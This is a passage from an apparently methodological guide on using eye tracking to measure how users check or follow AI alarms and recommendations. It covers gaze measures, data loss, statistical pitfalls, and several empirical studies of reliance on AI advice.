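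Areas for moving objects have to move with them. In a simulation, the software can save each drone icon's position on the map for every frame. In recorded video, the researcher can draw the area by hand in some frames and let software fill in the rest, or use an image recognition model to outline the drone in every frame. The outline still needs a margin, and someone should check a sample of frames, since the model may lose track of a drone that flies behind a tree.

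### Setting the time window

For each alarm, the natural window starts when the alarm appears and ends when the user responds. If the user never responds, the window needs a fixed end, such as the end of the 20-second trial. Periods without an alarm have no onset or response to mark the start and end of a window, so their windows should all have the same length.

The task log and the eye tracker must share a clock, because an undetected delay of 300 ms would place a whole fixation before the alarm when it came after, or the reverse. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed a brief visual marker before each trial to align the two recordings.

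Some fixations begin before the alarm and end after it. If the user has been looking at the video for 200 ms when the alarm appears and continues for another 300 ms, only the 300 ms after the alarm belong in the window. Recording gaze in the few seconds before the alarm also helps, because a user who has just inspected drone 3 has less reason to look at its video again and, without that recording, would seem not to have checked it.

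### Computing the measures

Suppose an alarm appears for drone 3, and the user presses a key to order a landing after making seven fixations: alarm 300 ms, video 400 ms, alarm 200 ms, video 500 ms, video 350 ms, telemetry 250 ms, alarm 150 ms. The first fixation begins 250 ms after the alarm appears, each saccade between fixations takes 40 ms, and the user presses the key as the last fixation ends, at 2,640 ms.

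| | Alarm | Video | Telemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation count | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Dwell time | 650 ms | 1,250 ms | 250 ms |
| Dwell share | 30% | 58% | 12% |
| Revisits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Time to first fixation | 250 ms | 590 ms | 2,200 ms |

*Dwell share* is an area's dwell time divided by the total dwell time for all areas, here 650/2,150 for the alarm. *Time to first fixation* is the time from the alarm's appearance to the start of the first fixation in the area. The two consecutive fixations on the video belong to one visit, so the video has two visits, one of them a revisit.

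A *transition* is a move of gaze from one area to another. There are five here: two from alarm to video, and one each from video to alarm, video to telemetry, and telemetry to alarm. Three of the five are therefore between the alarm and the video.

The fixation detector's settings also affect these results. With a minimum duration of 200 ms, the detector discards the last fixation, which leaves the alarm with two fixations, 500 ms of dwell time and one revisit.

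Researchers also define dwell time differently. Buehler, Herling and colleagues (2021), in *Differing Visual Behavior Between Inexperienced and Experienced Critical Care Nurses*, counted saccades and blinks as part of it. By that definition, the saccade between the two consecutive video fixations raises the video's dwell time to 1,290 ms, and a 300 ms blink during that visit would raise it further. Hooge and colleagues (2025) describe an international standard, used to study how long drivers look at the road or the dashboard, in which a glance also includes the saccade into the area. Under that standard, the video's dwell time would be 1,370 ms. Some writers use "dwell" to mean a single visit instead of the total.

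Dwell share depends on the denominator. Han and colleagues divided by response time, which would reduce the alarm's share from 30% to 25% (650/2,640). A single stray sample outside the video could create a false revisit, so a sensible rule is to count a revisit only after a fixation somewhere else.

### Making fair comparisons

Users who take longer to decide have more time to look at everything. Han and colleagues asked 56 people with clinical training to judge chest X-rays with the help of an AI. Half of the participants could open a card that told them what to check in the image. When the AI was wrong, the results were as follows:

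| | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions between AI output and X-ray | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Transitions per second | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| Dwell time on X-ray | 4.26 s | 5.12 s |

The card group made 41% more transitions than the other group, but only 20% more per second. They looked at the X-ray for 20% longer, but the share of response time spent on it was almost the same in both groups. Researchers would conclude that the card increased inspection if they reported only dwell time, and that it had no effect if they reported only the share.

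Rates and shares can be misleading too. A user who looks from the alarm to the video and back in two seconds makes one transition per second. Another who makes four transitions in eight seconds has half that rate but has compared the alarm and the video more often. Shares of looking time add up to 100%, so if a longer alarm message draws more looking time, the video's share falls even if the user inspects the video exactly as before.

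Dwell time or the number of visits is therefore the better measure of how much evidence the user inspected. Shares are suited to questions about how users divide their attention, and rates to comparing windows of different lengths, such as periods of monitoring without an alarm. For counts, a model can take the length of the window into account:

ln(expected transitions) = a + b × x + ln(T)

Here x is 1 for one version of the alarm and 0 for the other, and T is the length of the window in seconds, which statisticians call the *exposure*. The ratio of the two rates is e^b, so a b of 0.18 means about 20% more transitions per second. The model assumes that transitions double when the time doubles, which is doubtful for a user who checks the video once and then hesitates. If the new alarm slows users down by making them check more, adjusting for time also removes part of the effect the researcher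 wants to measure. It is safer to report the unadjusted counts and the response times as well.

Dwell times often include many zeros because some users never look at the video. One solution is to analyse first whether users looked at all and then, for those who did, how long they looked.

Larger areas also attract more gaze by chance. If the video fills 40% of the screen and the alarm panel 5%, random gaze would land on the video eight times as often. Some researchers make their areas similar in size, as in *Analysis of human-oriented facial signals of the domestic dog*, a study of where people look on dogs' faces. Dividing dwell time by area is another option, but it can overcorrect because people don't look at random and rarely fixate on empty margins. The best comparison is usually between the same area in two conditions, such as the video with a good alarm and the same video with a bad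 one.

Message length also affects dwell time. If reading takes about 250 ms per word, a 4-word alarm takes one second to read and a 12-word alarm takes three, even if users treat both the same way. Researchers can make the messages equally long or include word count in the statistical model. Dividing dwell time by word count is a rougher correction, because users may skip most of a long message.

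### Missing data and exclusions

Niehorster and colleagues calculate data loss as

data loss = 1 − valid samples / (duration × sampling rate).

Blinks alone can account for up to about 10%. Even a modest loss can distort the results, depending on when it happens. If the tracker loses the eye during the second fixation in the example, the 400 ms look at the video, only 15% of the window is missing, but the first two looks at the alarm seem to be one visit. The alarm's revisits fall from two to one, the video's from one to none, and the video's dwell time from 1,250 to 850 ms.

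Gaze data are rarely lost at random. A screen-mounted tracker may lose track of users when they look down at the keyboard, or lose track of one group more often than another. *No Effects of Auditory and Visual White Noise on Oculomotor Control*, a study of children with and without ADHD, found that the groups differed significantly in data loss but not in accuracy or precision. In a comparison of two alarms, a similar difference in data loss could be mistaken for a difference in how much users check. Software can fill gaps of a few samples, but longer gaps should be left as missing data.

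The researcher also has to distinguish missing data from a true zero. If the tracking was good and the user never looked at the video, the dwell time is zero and belongs in the analysis. Excluding the window because it has "no video data" would remove the users who didn't check the video.

Exclusion rules are best set in advance. For example, the researcher might exclude users whose validation error exceeds the margin around the areas, and windows with more than 25% data loss. Niehorster and colleagues also mention excluding recordings that are more than two standard deviations worse than the average, but if all recordings are poor, this rule will keep most of them. Han and colleagues excluded 59 of 1,343 trials from the gaze analysis because of tracking problems but kept them in the analysis of decisions. Keeping such trials lets the researcher check whether users accepted the AI's advice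 equally often in trials with and without usable gaze data.

### Too many measures

Eye-tracking software can produce dozens of measures, many of which overlap. Dwell time, for example, is the fixation count multiplied by the average fixation duration. Users who look at the video for longer usually also make more fixations on it and return to it more often, so significant results on all three measures may reflect a single difference.

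Buehler and colleagues recorded where 28 intensive care nurses looked on a partly automated ventilator. They used five measures and five areas, which allowed 25 comparisons between experienced and inexperienced nurses. If the two groups didn't differ and the 25 tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. The measures overlap, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%. The researchers named dwell time as their main measure in advance, which reduces this risk. They describe a correction for comparisons between areas but none for comparisons between the two groups of nurses. Experienced nurses had longer dwell times, longer average fixations and longer first fixations on the panel for automated oxygen control. These measures are related, so the three results are weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

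For AI alarms, a sensible main measure is dwell time on the evidence between the alarm and the user's response, or whether the user looked at the evidence during that time. The researcher can label the other measures exploratory or use a stricter significance threshold. With 25 tests, dividing 0.05 by 25 gives a threshold of 0.002, which is stricter than necessary when the measures overlap.

### What to report

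*Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)* (Dunn, Alexander and colleagues, 2023) lists 12 items that every eye-tracking study should report. These include the tracker's model, software version and sampling rate, restrictions on head movement, the lighting, the calibration, the measurement error, the processing steps and the data loss. Studies that report positions on a screen should also give the user's distance from the screen.

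To repeat an analysis of alarms, other researchers also need the coordinates and margins of each area, preferably drawn on a screenshot, and the rules for pop-ups and moving objects. They need the fixation detector and its thresholds, the start and end of each time window, the exact definition of each measure, and the number of users and windows excluded under each rule. A sentence like "We measured dwell time on the video with an eye tracker" gives almost none of this. The video's dwell time in the same seven-fixation sequence could be 1,250, 1,290 or 1,370 ms, depending on which of the definitions above is used.

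## Interpreting gaze as checking or following

Suppose a user looks at drone 3's rotor alarm for two seconds and then orders a landing. The user may have found the alarm convincing, doubted it and read it twice, or had trouble reading the small text. A long look at the video is just as ambiguous, because the user may be checking carefully or may be unable to tell whether the rotor is turning. Dwell time could be the same in all these cases.

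### Choosing and checking

Two accounts predict a link between gaze and reliance, but they can lead to opposite conclusions. On the *preference account*, people look more at whatever they are about to choose, so a long look at the AI's output suggests that they will follow it. On the *verification account*, people look more at the evidence when they rely less on the AI.

The preference account comes from research on how people choose between things they can see. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), people compared two AI-generated images and picked one. About one second before they responded, their gaze shifted towards the image they chose.

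A study of fact-checking with an AI gives some support to the verification account, although it did not use eye tracking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found that people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, but the link was modest (r = −0.29). One participant in *Show me the evidence*, which apparently reports the same experiment, explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

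People who trusted the AI more also used its explanations slightly more. An area of interest that covers both the AI's explanation and the raw evidence would therefore mix looking that increases with trust and looking that decreases with it. In the drone task, a caption such as "vibration detected in front rotor" needs a separate area from the video.

The two accounts conflict most clearly when a suspicious user compares the alarm with the video. Each look back at the alarm adds to its dwell time. On the preference account, the longer dwell time would be a sign of acceptance, but on the verification account it is part of a check that may well end with the user rejecting the alarm.

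Timing can help, because gaze in the image experiment shifted towards the chosen image only in the last second or so. A long look at the video well before the decision is more likely to be a check. But each image in that experiment was itself an option, whereas a drone user chooses between landing and flying on. On the screen, only the buttons correspond to those options, and a user may look at "land" in the last second just to aim the mouse.

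### Where people look when the AI is wrong

If doubt makes people look longer, they should look longer at bad advice than at good advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, tested this with 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital's simulation suite. The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, examined a mannequin that stood in for a patient with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. An AI screen then showed recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and the doctors could revise their choices. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made some unsafe.

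The doctors made an average of 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe (p = 0.002). A long look at the AI's output therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user is about to adopt it. But unsafe doses are also unusual, and people may look longer at a surprising number whether or not they accept it.

The doctors did not clearly look at the explanations more when the advice was unsafe. The explanations received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, with overlapping confidence intervals (77 to 111 and 59 to 90). That is still a 25% increase in fixations, compared with 37% for the whole screen. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect a difference of this size, so the doctors may have consulted the explanations more when the advice was unsafe.

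The researchers also calculated how far each doctor moved towards the AI:

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 200 ml of fluid per hour, saw a recommendation of 400 and settled on 250 would have a score of 0.25. The number of fixations did not correlate strongly with this score for either drug or either kind of advice. Fixation counts differed on average between safe and unsafe advice, but they were little use for telling which doctors had followed the advice.

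Han and colleagues measured gaze on the evidence as well as on the AI's output. Their participants judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, and the AI was wrong about six of them. Participants looked back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often when the AI was wrong. The card that told them what to check increased these shifts whether the AI was right or wrong, but its effect was about twice as large (on a logarithmic scale) when the AI was wrong.

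Participants may have noticed something suspicious and checked it, but the AI was wrong about the same six X-rays for everyone, and these may have been harder to read. The researchers adjusted for difficulty, but only with a rough rating they had assigned when preparing the task. The comparison between people with and without the card is safer because both groups saw the same X-rays with the same advice. However, the card directed people to particular parts of the image, so they may have made some of the extra looks because they were following the card rather than doubting the AI. Han and colleagues warn that frequent transitions may reflect uncertainty, a difficult task or a demanding interface.

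### Checking the evidence and still following the AI

Han and colleagues also logged whether participants zoomed in on the X-ray or, where available, opened the card. The percentages they report imply the following counts for the wrong recommendations, 168 in each group:

| | Without card | With card |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, no logged check | 63 | 52 |
| Followed the AI after a logged check | 19 | 21 |
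| Rejected the AI, no logged check | 57 | 53 |
| Rejected the AI after a logged check | 29 | 42 |

In 40 cases, participants made a logged check and followed wrong advice anyway. Without the card, they followed 40% of the wrong recommendations they checked and 53% of those they didn't. With the card, the figures were 33% and 50%. Checking may have prevented some errors, but participants chose when to check and may have done so mostly when they already doubted the AI. That would make checking look more effective than it was.

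People can inspect the right evidence and still get the answer wrong for several reasons. The researchers had avoided X-rays with very obvious findings, so a participant could examine the image in earnest, remain unsure, and then might simply accept the AI's answer. A user may also search only for signs that the AI is right. Someone who has just read "rotor fault" can easily mistake a little motion blur in the video for a wobble. Others may have already decided and look at the evidence only for reassurance.

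The table also shows that a log of clicks isn't enough to tell whether people checked the advice. In 110 cases, participants rejected the wrong advice without any logged check. In many of these cases, they had probably seen the problem by looking at the X-ray, which was always on display.

### Looking without seeing

People can look directly at something and fail to notice it, particularly when their mind is on another task. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, studied this with 26 students who watched a 50-minute recording of simulated air traffic. The students had to count aircraft and record the type of each of 189 warnings, each shown for 10 seconds. They never looked at the warning in 328 cases, and in another 109 they fixated on it but didn't record it.

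These 109 warnings didn't differ significantly from correctly recorded ones in the number of fixations or their total duration (adjusted p = 1.000 for both), but the students tended to look at them later (p = 0.045). Warnings they recorded as the wrong type tended to have more and longer fixations than the others, as one would expect if the students were struggling to understand them, but the differences weren't significant.

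The researchers counted fixations over the full 10 seconds for warnings that students didn't record, but only up to the moment of recording for the rest. The unrecorded warnings might have had fewer fixations if the periods had been equal. Some students may also have noticed a warning but been too busy counting aircraft to record it. The 109 cases are therefore an upper estimate of how often students looked at a warning without noticing it.

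The reverse also happens. In Li (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen Through Fixation Dynamics*, 38 people with air traffic control training or long experience of simulated control directed 17 aircraft over 40 minutes. From time to time, an aircraft's label turned red for five seconds, and participants had to press a key when they noticed it. The analysis covered 421 of these alerts:

| | Responded | Did not respond | Total |
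|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixated on the alert** | 291 | 21 | 312 |
| **Did not fixate on it** | 57 | 52 | 109 |

Participants responded to 93% of the alerts they fixated on, but also to 52% of those they didn't, so treating an alert without a fixation as missed would be wrong more than half the time. The eye tracker's error was up to 1°, so in some of these 57 cases participants may have looked at the alert but been recorded as looking just outside it. A label that turns red is also easy to notice from the corner of the eye. When the detail is too fine to see that way, such as a crack in a rotor, a missing fixation is better evidence that someone didn't check.

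### Watching a problem develop

A user who accepts an alarm at once may have been watching the problem develop. Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tried to detect this automatically, because a loud alarm is just a nuisance to someone who already expects it. They asked 24 engineering students to watch graphs from a simulated industrial plant and click on any they thought would set off an alarm within four seconds. The students also had to keep the water in a tank at the right level on another screen.

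In three of the four conditions, the system muted the alarm and made it less conspicuous, but only if the student had fixated on the relevant graph at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm. The reading also had to be close to its limit, fluctuating widely or on course to cross the limit, depending on the condition. When both requirements were met, the odds that the student had correctly predicted the alarm were 3.9 times as high as when they weren't (95% interval 2.3 to 6.7).

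Even so, students often failed to predict an alarm when their gaze had met the requirement. The odds of meeting it were about three times as high for fluctuating graphs as for other kinds, but students weren't significantly better at predicting alarms for fluctuating graphs. Herdt and colleagues suggest that the extra looks may have been a sign of uncertainty, or that the graph's movement simply attracted attention. The odds ratio of 3.9 reflects how the reading behaved as well as the student's gaze, so it doesn't show how informative gaze is on its own.

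Two looks at drone 3's rotor speed before the alarm make it more plausible that the user anticipated the fault, but they are not enough to count the user as having checked, especially if the reading was fluctuating.

### Gaze that the alarm itself attracts

A bright alarm attracts gaze whether or not the user believes it. Wu and Feit (2025), in *Understanding and Predicting Temporal Visual Attention Influenced by Dynamic Highlights*, measured this in 28 people monitoring four simulated drones on a dashboard with 32 icons. Participants had to press a key whenever a reading became critical, for example when a rotor stopped. In 33 of the 64 critical situations, the icon's background turned yellow.

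The highlighted icon received about half of the participants' visual attention within a second. Without a highlight, a critical icon received about a tenth over the first five seconds, and an even spread over all 32 icons would give each about 3%. Attention to the highlighted icon began to fall after 0.6 to 1 second, and by five seconds it was close to the level for icons without a highlight.

Highlights helped people detect the problem. They noticed 96% of the highlighted situations, in 1.3 seconds on average, and 75% of the others, in 5.2 seconds. But they looked less at the rest of the dashboard when something was highlighted. Wu and Feit sometimes asked participants about other readings, and the icons for those readings had received an average of 1.3 fixations with a highlight and 2.6 without one.

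People also looked at a critical icon fewer times when it was highlighted (6.4 fixations against 8.7) and returned to it less often. Wu and Feit suggest that people may have engaged with the icon less thoroughly. People may instead have needed fewer looks because "rotor off" is readable at a glance. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because highlights appeared only in critical situations, so nobody had a false one to reject, and the icon was both the alarm and the evidence for it.

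To interpret gaze after an alarm, the researcher therefore needs to know how much of it the highlight would have attracted anyway. One way to measure this is to occasionally flash an equally bright highlight that users know has no meaning. Suppose a user looks at drone 3's panel for 0.3 seconds in a typical five-second period, for 1.5 seconds after a meaningless highlight and for 2.6 seconds after an alarm. Of the 2.3 seconds added after an alarm, the highlight alone accounts for 1.2, so only the remaining 1.1 can be a response to what the alarm means. The meaningless highlights have to be rare, or users will learn to ignore them and the baseline will be too low.

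The baseline should also cover the rest of the screen. If users neglect the other three drones just as much after a meaningless highlight, the neglect is a side effect of the display rather than a sign that they trust the alarm.

### Trust and monitoring in automated cars

If trust leads people to check less, drivers who trust an automated car should watch the road and mirrors less. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, describe earlier work by Hergeth and colleagues that found this pattern. The results were less clear in Cai and Demir's own experiment, in which thirty-four people drove a simulated car that could take over the driving, and afterwards rated their trust in it from 1 to 7. A tablet showed them the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks, and how well the car could perceive its surroundings.

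While the car was driving itself, people with higher trust took longer to first look at the central mirror (p = 0.023). Cai and colleagues also report that people with higher trust looked more at the tablet, which they interpret as a shift from monitoring to secondary tasks. But the drivers had no secondary tasks, and the tablet displayed information about the automation, so they could just as well have been looking at it to monitor the car.

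The statistical model makes this interpretation even more doubtful. For automated driving, the predicted change in looking time on the tablet is roughly 0.02 × t + 0.18 × t², where t is the number of standard deviations by which a driver's trust is above or below average. This gives 0.44 for a driver 1.5 standard deviations above average and 0.38 for one 1.5 below, so on this curve very distrustful drivers looked at the tablet almost as much as very trusting ones. Perhaps distrustful drivers were checking the car and trusting ones were just reading, but 34 drivers are too few to be confident about the shape of the curve.

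The researchers tested 78 effects of trust on gaze and found eight significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. They also write in their discussion that drivers with higher trust paid less attention to the speedometer, but they found no significant effect of trust on attention to the speedometer.

Less monitoring isn't necessarily a mistake. Cai and colleagues cite an experiment by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road when driving themselves and 41% when the car was driving. A driver who isn't steering needs less information from the road, so the drop alone doesn't show that 41% is too little.

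### How much checking is enough

The human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this point about automation in general in 2000. They argued that even a perfect monitor will miss some faults, because nobody can look at everything at once, so a missed fault does not show that an operator was complacent, as researchers often claimed. To show that someone checks too little, a researcher has to work out how often that person ought to check and then show that they check less often.

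For a single alarm, this means comparing the cost of checking with the cost of the errors it would prevent. Suppose half of all rotor alarms are true, a needless landing costs 10 points, ignoring a real fault costs 100, and watching the video costs 2 because other drones have to wait. The average costs per alarm are:

- **Land without checking:** 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.
- **Ignore the alarm:** 0.5 × 100 = 50 points.
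- **Check, then decide:** 2 points, if the video always shows the truth.

The user should check, and checking would be worthwhile as long as it lost them less than 5 points. Landing without checking is over-reliance here, even if the alarm turns out to be true.

Small changes can reverse this conclusion. If 90% of alarms are true, landing without checking loses only 1 point on average (0.1 × 10), so a check that loses 2 points isn't worth making. If half are true but a failing rotor has a 10% chance of breaking during the check, the delay loses another 5 points on average (0.5 × 0.1 × 100), and the user should land at once.

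Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the quality of the evidence. Suppose the video is wrong one time in ten. When it shows a healthy rotor, there is still a 10% chance of a fault, so the user loses 10 points on average by ignoring the alarm and 9 by landing. The user should therefore land whatever the video shows, and has no reason to watch it. An eye tracker would record no verification, even though the user is behaving sensibly.

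For periods without an alarm, the question is how often to scan the drones. Suppose faults that the AI doesn't announce occur at a rate of r per minute, each costs h points for every minute it goes unnoticed, and a scan costs s points and always reveals a fault. With T minutes between scans, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so

cost per minute = s/T + r × h × T/2.

The best scanning interval is T = √(2s / (r × h)). With s = 1, h = 5 and one fault every 10 minutes, a user without an AI should scan every 2 minutes. If an AI announces 90% of the faults, r falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and the best interval rises to 6.3 minutes. A user who scans a third as often once the AI is running is therefore scanning at close to the best rate, although some unannounced faults will go unnoticed for up to six minutes.

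This calculation treats all readings alike, but some need more attention than others. Herdt and colleagues describe earlier research in which people looked more often at readings that were close to a limit or fluctuated unpredictably. A sensible standard would likewise require more checks of a drone with a nearly empty battery than of one that has just taken off. The number of checks needed also depends on how many faults the AI misses. In Wu and Feit's experiment, nearly half of the critical situations had no highlight, so users had good reason to keep scanning.

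Researchers can rarely know all these costs in a real control room. They can still calculate the best amount of checking for a low and a high estimate of each cost, and call users over-reliant only if they check less than both amounts.

### Controls that make gaze easier to interpret

The most useful control for both gaze and decisions is to choose at random which AI recommendations are wrong. Han and colleagues, for example, could have shown each X-ray with the right recommendation to half of their participants and with the wrong one to the rest.

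Mixing true and false alarms also reveals whether users take in what they look at. Suppose users F and G each look at the video after 12 true alarms and 12 false ones, for the same length of time:

| After looking at the video | User F | User G |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms accepted (of 12) | 12 | 12 |
| False alarms accepted (of 12) | 2 | 11 |

Users F and G have identical dwell times, but only F's decisions depend on what the video shows. G may be looking at the video without taking it in, misreading it or waiting for it to finish. Whatever the reason, looking at the video isn't an effective check for G.

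Recording gaze on both the alarm and the evidence also helps. Three seconds on the alarm and none on the video suggests hesitation or difficulty with the message, whereas three seconds on each, with several transitions between them, is much more consistent with the person comparing the two.

The order of looks can rule out some interpretations. A user who looks at the alarm, then the video and then the "land" button may have used the video to decide, but one who looks at the video only after clicking can't have used it. Some users will decide before they click, so a look at the video just before the click may come too late to affect the decision. To account for this, the researcher can repeat the analysis without the final second before the response, which also removes most of the gaze that people direct at an option just before choosing it.

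*Recall probes* test whether the user took in the evidence. Immediately after a decision, the screen goes blank and a question appears, such as "Was the drone over water or land?" The answer should be visible in the video but impossible to guess from the alarm. With two equally likely answers, users who saw nothing will still be right half the time, so the researcher needs to correct for guessing:

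share who knew = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

If users answer 80% of these questions correctly, about 60% knew the answer (0.3/0.5). A correct answer shows that the user took in part of the video, though not necessarily the rotor. Questions about the rotor are more relevant, but a user who believed the alarm may answer "damaged" without having looked. False alarms solve this problem, because only someone who saw the video has good reason to answer "undamaged".

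Wu and Feit's questions about other readings show why probes are useful alongside gaze data. Participants looked at the icons for those readings only about half as often when there was a highlight, but their scores were almost the same with a highlight (49%) as without one (51%). Gaze alone would have suggested a serious loss of awareness. However, each person answered only 10 questions during highlighted situations, so the study could have missed a small loss.

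Frequent probes, like repeated questions about checking, may make users check more. It is therefore best to use probes after only a few randomly chosen alarms, and to include a group that never sees a probe.

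## Comparing the three measures in one experiment

If agreement, self-report and gaze all measure reliance, people who score high on one should usually score high on the others. In *Understanding User Reliance on AI in Assisted Decision-Making*, Cao and Huang (2022) recorded all three from the same people as they solved puzzles with coloured blocks.

### The block task

Each participant saw a picture of a structure made of 15 coloured cubes and had to work out how it would look from directly above or directly below. They answered by colouring the squares of a 4-by-4 grid. The view from below was harder because it takes an extra mental rotation. Participants did one practice trial for each view without AI, then ten trials with AI, alternating between the two views.

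The AI's suggestion was a second grid, already filled in. It appeared only after the participant had clicked on four different squares, so that people would start to form their own answer. They had unlimited time and received no feedback. Each person worked with one of three AIs:

- The perfect AI got every square right.
- The medium AI got one square wrong in four of the ten trials, so 97.5% of its squares were right.
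- The poor AI got several squares wrong in every trial, so 49% of its squares were right.

Agreement was the share of the 16 squares on which the participant's final answer matched the AI's suggestion. For self-reported reliance, participants rated the statement "I relied on the AI suggestion in the previous task" from 1 to 7 after each trial. Gaze share was the time they spent fixating on the AI's grid, divided by their total fixation time on that grid, the picture and their own grid.

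Cao and Huang recruited 42 people. Two left partway through and five moved out of the eye tracker's range too often, which reduced the sample to 35: 14 with the perfect AI, 10 with the medium one and 11 with the poor one. The researchers also dropped three trials with no usable gaze data and analysed the remaining 347.

The experiment tested AI suggestions rather than alarms, so some of its results may not apply to alarms. A suggestion appeared in every trial, so the results can't show how people rely on the absence of an alarm. Participants also had no competing task. Most importantly, copying a grid requires looking at it repeatedly to read the colours, whereas a user can read an alarm such as "rotor fault, drone 3" in one glance. People who rely more on the AI might therefore look at its output more in the block task, but not when the output is an alarm.

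### What changed each measure

The gaze shares below for the three AIs are approximate because each is the average of the figures for the two halves of the period after the suggestion appeared.

| | Perfect AI | Medium AI | Poor AI | Effect of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.55 | Not significant |
| Self-reported reliance | 4.68 | 3.58 | 2.53 | Not significant (p = 0.057) |
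| Gaze share | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.13 on easy trials, 0.17 on hard ones |

The AI's accuracy had a large effect on agreement and self-reported reliance, but no significant main effect on gaze share (p = 0.487). But with only 10 to 14 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Gaze share was the only measure that difficulty clearly affected.

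The timing of the looks helps explain this. On hard trials, participants spent 17% of their looking time on the AI's grid throughout the period after the suggestion appeared. On easy trials, they spent 9% in the first half of that period and about 17% in the second. Of the 24 participants who mentioned the AI when describing their strategy, 18 said they had finished their own answer and then compared it with the AI's. Many of the late looks on easy trials were therefore probably final checks of the participants' own work, which most people would not call relying on an AI.

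### A "strong" correlation of 0.19

In their abstract, Cao and Huang describe a strong positive correlation between gaze share and both of the other measures. The correlation with agreement was 0.19 on both easy and hard trials, so gaze share accounted for about 4% of the variation in agreement (0.19² = 0.036). If both measures were normally distributed, someone who used gaze share to guess whether agreement was above average would be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

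Gaze share correlated more closely with self-reported reliance, at 0.37 on hard trials and 0.30 on easy ones, accounting for 14% and 9% of the variation. It barely correlated with trust ratings (0.04 and 0.07). Cao and Huang don't report how closely agreement correlated with self-reported reliance. Cao, Ke and colleagues (2023) later estimated reliance from gaze halfway through the task in *Eyes are the Windows to AI Reliance*, but gaze share alone is too weakly related to agreement for that.

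These correlations also treat every trial as independent. The 174 hard trials came from only 35 people, who did about five each, so they carry less information than 174 independent trials would. A rough correction is

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂],

where N is the number of trials, m is the number per person, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the shares of the variation in each measure that come from differences between people. If half of the variation in both measures comes from such differences, the 174 trials are worth 174 / (1 + 4 × 0.25) = 87 independent ones. In the extreme case, they are worth only 35. The 95% intervals for the hard trials would then be roughly:

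| Effective sample | Gaze and agreement (0.19) | Gaze and self-report (0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 174 | 0.04 to 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
| 87 | −0.02 to 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.54 |
| 35 | −0.15 to 0.49 | 0.04 to 0.63 |

The link between gaze and self-report is probably real, but the link between gaze and agreement may not be.

The pooled trials also mix people who used different AIs. Those with the poor AI agreed with it much less and looked at it slightly less. These group differences alone would produce a correlation of just under 0.1 between gaze and agreement, even if the two were unrelated among people using the same AI.

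Rejc also pooled repeated measurements in the juice-machine study but found a different pattern. People who trusted the AI more spent more time looking at its chat window (r = 0.33). But the number of wrong instructions they followed was almost unrelated to how long they looked at the chat window (r = −0.13) or at the manual they could have checked (r = −0.10). The p-value of 0.015 for the first correlation implies 54 observations, three from each of 18 people. With 18 independent observations, the p-value would be about 0.18. In the other study, gaze was related to reported reliance but not to trust. Neither study's pattern is well enough established to build on.

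### Differences between people and changes within a person

People who look at the video more may accept fewer alarms than others, even if each person accepts more alarms at times when they look more. The reverse is also possible. A manager deciding which operators to retrain needs to compare different people, while a designer of real-time warnings needs to compare the same person at different times.

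Suppose three users each complete three blocks of 12 alarms. The table shows their average time on the video per alarm, followed by the number of alarms they accept:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User H | 1 s, 7 | 2 s, 6 | 3 s, 5 | 2 s, 6 |
| User J | 3 s, 9 | 4 s, 8 | 5 s, 7 | 4 s, 8 |
| User K | 5 s, 11 | 6 s, 10 | 7 s, 9 | 6 s, 10 |

Every user accepts one fewer alarm for each extra second they spend on the video, so the correlation within each person is −1. But the users who look longest on average also accept the most alarms, so the correlation across the three users' averages is +1. Perhaps K finds the video hard to read, stares at it and then accepts the alarm anyway. Pooling all nine blocks gives a correlation of 0.60, which would lead the designer to think that looking longer at the video makes people accept more alarms. This kind of reversal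 is called *Simpson's paradox*.

In *Repeated Measures Correlation*, Bakdash and Marusich (2017) explain how to calculate the within-person correlation. The method fits one line per person, all with the same slope but each with its own height. This amounts to subtracting each person's average from their values and correlating what remains. The correlation has N(k − 1) − 1 degrees of freedom for N people with k measurements each, or 139 for 35 people with five trials each. *rmcorrShiny* is a free web app that does the calculation.

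The method is particularly useful for ratings, because adding 2 to all of one person's ratings doesn't change the result. But if looking longer goes with more acceptance for some people and less for others, the result may be close to zero. Plotting each person's data separately will show both patterns.

A researcher who wants both answers at once can use a multilevel model:

y = a + b₁ × (x − x̄) + b₂ × x̄ + u + e

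Here y is the number of alarms accepted, x is the time on the video in that block, and x̄ is the person's average time. b₁ is the within-person effect, b₂ is the between-person effect, u is whatever else makes that person differ from others, and e is the remaining error. In the example, b₁ is −1 and b₂ is +1. For the block task, the model would also need terms for difficulty and for which AI the person used.

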